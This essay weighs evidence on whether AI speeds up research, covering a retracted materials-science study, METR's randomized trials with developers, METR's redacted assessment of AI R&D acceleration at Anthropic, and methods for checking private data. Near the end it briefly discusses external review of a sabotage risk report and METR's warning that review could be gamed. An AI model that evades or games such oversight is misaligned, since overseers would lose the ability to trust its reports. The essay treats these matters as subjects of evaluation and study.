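Suppose that before seeing the paper, a reader would have expected such a tool to raise discoveries by 10%. The reader thinks the data are real with probability p and, to keep the sum simple, would accept the 44% figure in full if they are. If the data are invented, the paper contains no information about the tool, and the reader still expects 10%. The expected gain is then

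44p + 10(1 − p) per cent.

The average is 40.6% at p = 0.9, 27% at p = 0.5 and 10% at p = 0. A small doubt lowers it very little, which may be one reason so few people bothered with the doubt. But a reader at p = 0.9 believes that the gain is probably 44% and that there is a 1 in 10 chance of having learned nothing, and the average describes that belief poorly.

The paper's confidence intervals don't account for the chance that the data are invented. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, provided the data are real and the model is right. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the data are invented, the chance that the method works as intended falls to about 86% (0.9 × 0.95). Adding another thousand scientists to the dataset would narrow the interval without raising that chance.

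Without the study, the reader's estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, written by a physicist, gives much the same advice. It tells readers to treat the paper as containing no information and to undo any change of mind it caused. Someone who already believed the software companies' claims about faster materials research might have started at 30%, and should return to that. This is harder for people who first learned of the subject from the paper, because they have no earlier estimate to return to.

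### If the data had been real

If a materials company had confirmed every record, the paper would have shown that one specialised tool, at one firm, raised discoveries by 44% and prototypes by 17%. Which number matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A chemist may care about new compounds for their own sake, but someone forecasting economic growth needs to know whether people buy the resulting products, and the paper had no sales data.

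In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project. The time saved would then overstate the value added. A count of new compounds has a similar weakness, because a compound nobody uses counts as much as one used in every telephone.

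In software, too, gains seem to shrink before they reach the customer. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, the company whose data they used, AI made coding faster without apparent harm to quality, but had not yet improved business outcomes.

External validity would have been an even bigger problem for anyone estimating how much AI speeds up AI research itself. The tool described in the paper proposed compounds. AI researchers mostly use language models that write code and run experiments, so a gain from the materials tool would hardly be evidence of a gain from theirs. The bottlenecks also differ. A materials laboratory has to synthesise and test its candidates, while an AI laboratory needs computing power to train its models and people to decide what to try.

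Bottlenecks can turn a large gain on one task into a modest gain overall. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 55 (50 + 5), so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Readers raised this limit when discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR that tried to infer researchers' real gains from the much larger growth in Anthropic's code output. The limit applies if the researcher can't replace the other work with more code. Someone who can test ten rough ideas instead of thinking hard about one may exceed it.

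Another question is whether a gain leads to further gains. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity until everyone had one, with the microscope, which made research itself more efficient. The materials tool would be like the microscope. But better glass does little to improve the software that proposed it, whereas a better AI model can help build the next model. A single figure of 44% for materials couldn't show how strong this feedback is, or whether it exists.

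### Trials with public data

The source of the data is much clearer in METR's own experiments on programmers. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

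METR (2026) published the data from this trial and its follow-up, so anyone can redo the calculations. Published data could still be fabricated, but developers outside METR knew whether they had taken part and what they had been asked to do. Toner-Rodgers's paper named neither the scientists nor their firm, so readers couldn't check with them.

METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the earlier study. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

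METR nevertheless thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that its experiment was missing much of the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant.

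An invented example shows how much the choice of which tasks to submit can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 9 hours and three take 2, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, METR measures a fall from 70 hours to 63, a saving of 10%. That estimate is about two thirds too low, even though the submitted tasks are fairly assigned at random to be done with or without AI.

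Timing the work had also become difficult because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speed-up had grown. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none. The second design would stop developers from picking tasks, but the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

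These trials do well on provenance, but their comparison weakened as the tools improved. Their results apply most directly to experienced programmers on established projects. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it is not a sound estimate for an AI laboratory in late 2026.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

That requires someone to look inside the laboratories. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited METR to do so, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March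 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4.

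This is a before-and-after comparison with no untreated group, so METR had to judge how much of the change was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. If it is only 1.1 times the old rate, which is the lowest benchmark estimate, AI's contribution is only 8% of the old rate. The guess about AI's share is therefore of little use without a good estimate of the acceleration.

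Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Unlike in Toner-Rodgers's case, there is little reason to doubt that Anthropic's records exist, because METR's staff saw them. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and outsiders can't test those interpretations themselves.

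*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers need facts like these to decide how far to trust a judgement that outsiders cannot repeat.

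OpenAI published more of its figures that month but had no outside team in METR's position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

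However, a success rate doesn't measure how much agents speed up research. Suppose 100 tasks would each take a researcher three hours, or 300 hours in all. If agents complete 46 of them, the researcher still has to do the other 54, which takes 162 hours. If checking each of the 100 attempts takes half an hour, the total is 212 hours, and the agents have saved 88 hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, which is 12 more than without the agents. A reader therefore needs to know how long the checking takes and what the researcher does with any time saved.

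Counts of experiments are closer to research output, but they can rise for reasons other than AI. Discussing earlier OpenAI figures, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that experiments per researcher reached a record in August while available computing power was also growing substantially. Some of the extra experiments would presumably have happened without AI.

Still, figures from real work are valuable because benchmarks may overstate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as what OpenAI found on its own research tasks, and 41 times what Google found. METR's finding about Anthropic could still be right, since a test can exaggerate what a model can do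 and still correctly show that it is improving faster. But Naam also found that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. A doubling in the growth rate of benchmark scores may therefore mean much less than a doubling in useful research.

Asking staff does not reliably solve this problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Developers in METR's first trial had already badly misjudged their own speed.

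None of these sources measures the output of a working laboratory against a randomly chosen comparison group, as Toner-Rodgers's paper appeared to do. The physicist wrote in May 2025 that there was no solid evidence either way on whether AI tools speed up scientific discovery. There is now much more evidence about AI companies, but it does not show whether AI tools speed up discovery in a chemistry laboratory.

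### Checking data that nobody can publish

Strict demands for proof need not exclude the most relevant evidence, even when it is private. Companies have good commercial reasons to hide how they do research, and a reader who accepted only public data would have to ignore everything METR learned at Anthropic. But confirming that data exist is a much smaller request than publishing them, and there are several ways to do it.

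The easiest check is to ask the company. A supervisor or journal editor could promise to keep its name secret and ask whether it ran the experiment and agreed to share the results. In this case, that would probably have exposed the problem whichever account is true. If no company ran the experiment, nobody could have confirmed it, and if a company supplied data and then wanted to pull out, as Toner-Rodgers told other students, its lawyers would have said so.

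Anyone checking the data's source with the company has to contact someone the student did not choose. A professor who wrote to an address at corningresearch.com might have received a false confirmation. Telephoning the company's legal department would have been safer. Even if the company confirmed that it had supplied the data, that wouldn't show that the researcher had not altered them, so it would help to ask the company for a few basic totals to compare with the paper's, such as the number of teams, which changed between drafts.

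In November 2025, Dugan and Lahart reported that MIT economics professors had been discussing higher standards for graduate students' papers, including scrutiny of raw data, and that students were going out of their way to show that their work was genuine. The reporters did not describe any new rule. Acemoglu expected that "people will become more paranoid in economics".

Asking for the raw data would have exposed a student who had invented only the tables. Someone prepared to forge a contract might also have forged the records, although 1.6 million log entries are harder to fake convincingly than a table of averages. An inspector could look for work logged on public holidays or scientists with suspiciously similar habits. Getting the files directly from the company, or watching the student open them on its system, would be even better.

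Some economics journals employ a data editor, who checks that an author's data and code produce the published results. A data editor would probably have found the errors in this paper's tables. But invented data can pass this check if they produce the published results. The check also often happens after a journal has accepted a paper, and this paper reached policymakers before any journal had accepted it.

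Evaluators working inside a company provide a stronger check because they can question the people who collected the data and compare the company's public statements with what it knows. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Readers of the public version alone could hardly have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

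An evaluator inside the supposed materials company would have discovered within a day that there was no experiment. But placing an evaluator inside a company takes too much work to do for every student paper. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, which is more than half a year of one person's work. The arrangement also depends on the company's goodwill. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

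Outside review is also not designed to catch a company that sets out to deceive. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR still warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

If a second group with legal powers also read the full report, less would depend on one evaluator's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report and the evidence behind it. A congressional committee could ask its own experts to read the redacted passages in private and say whether they agreed with METR, without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors.
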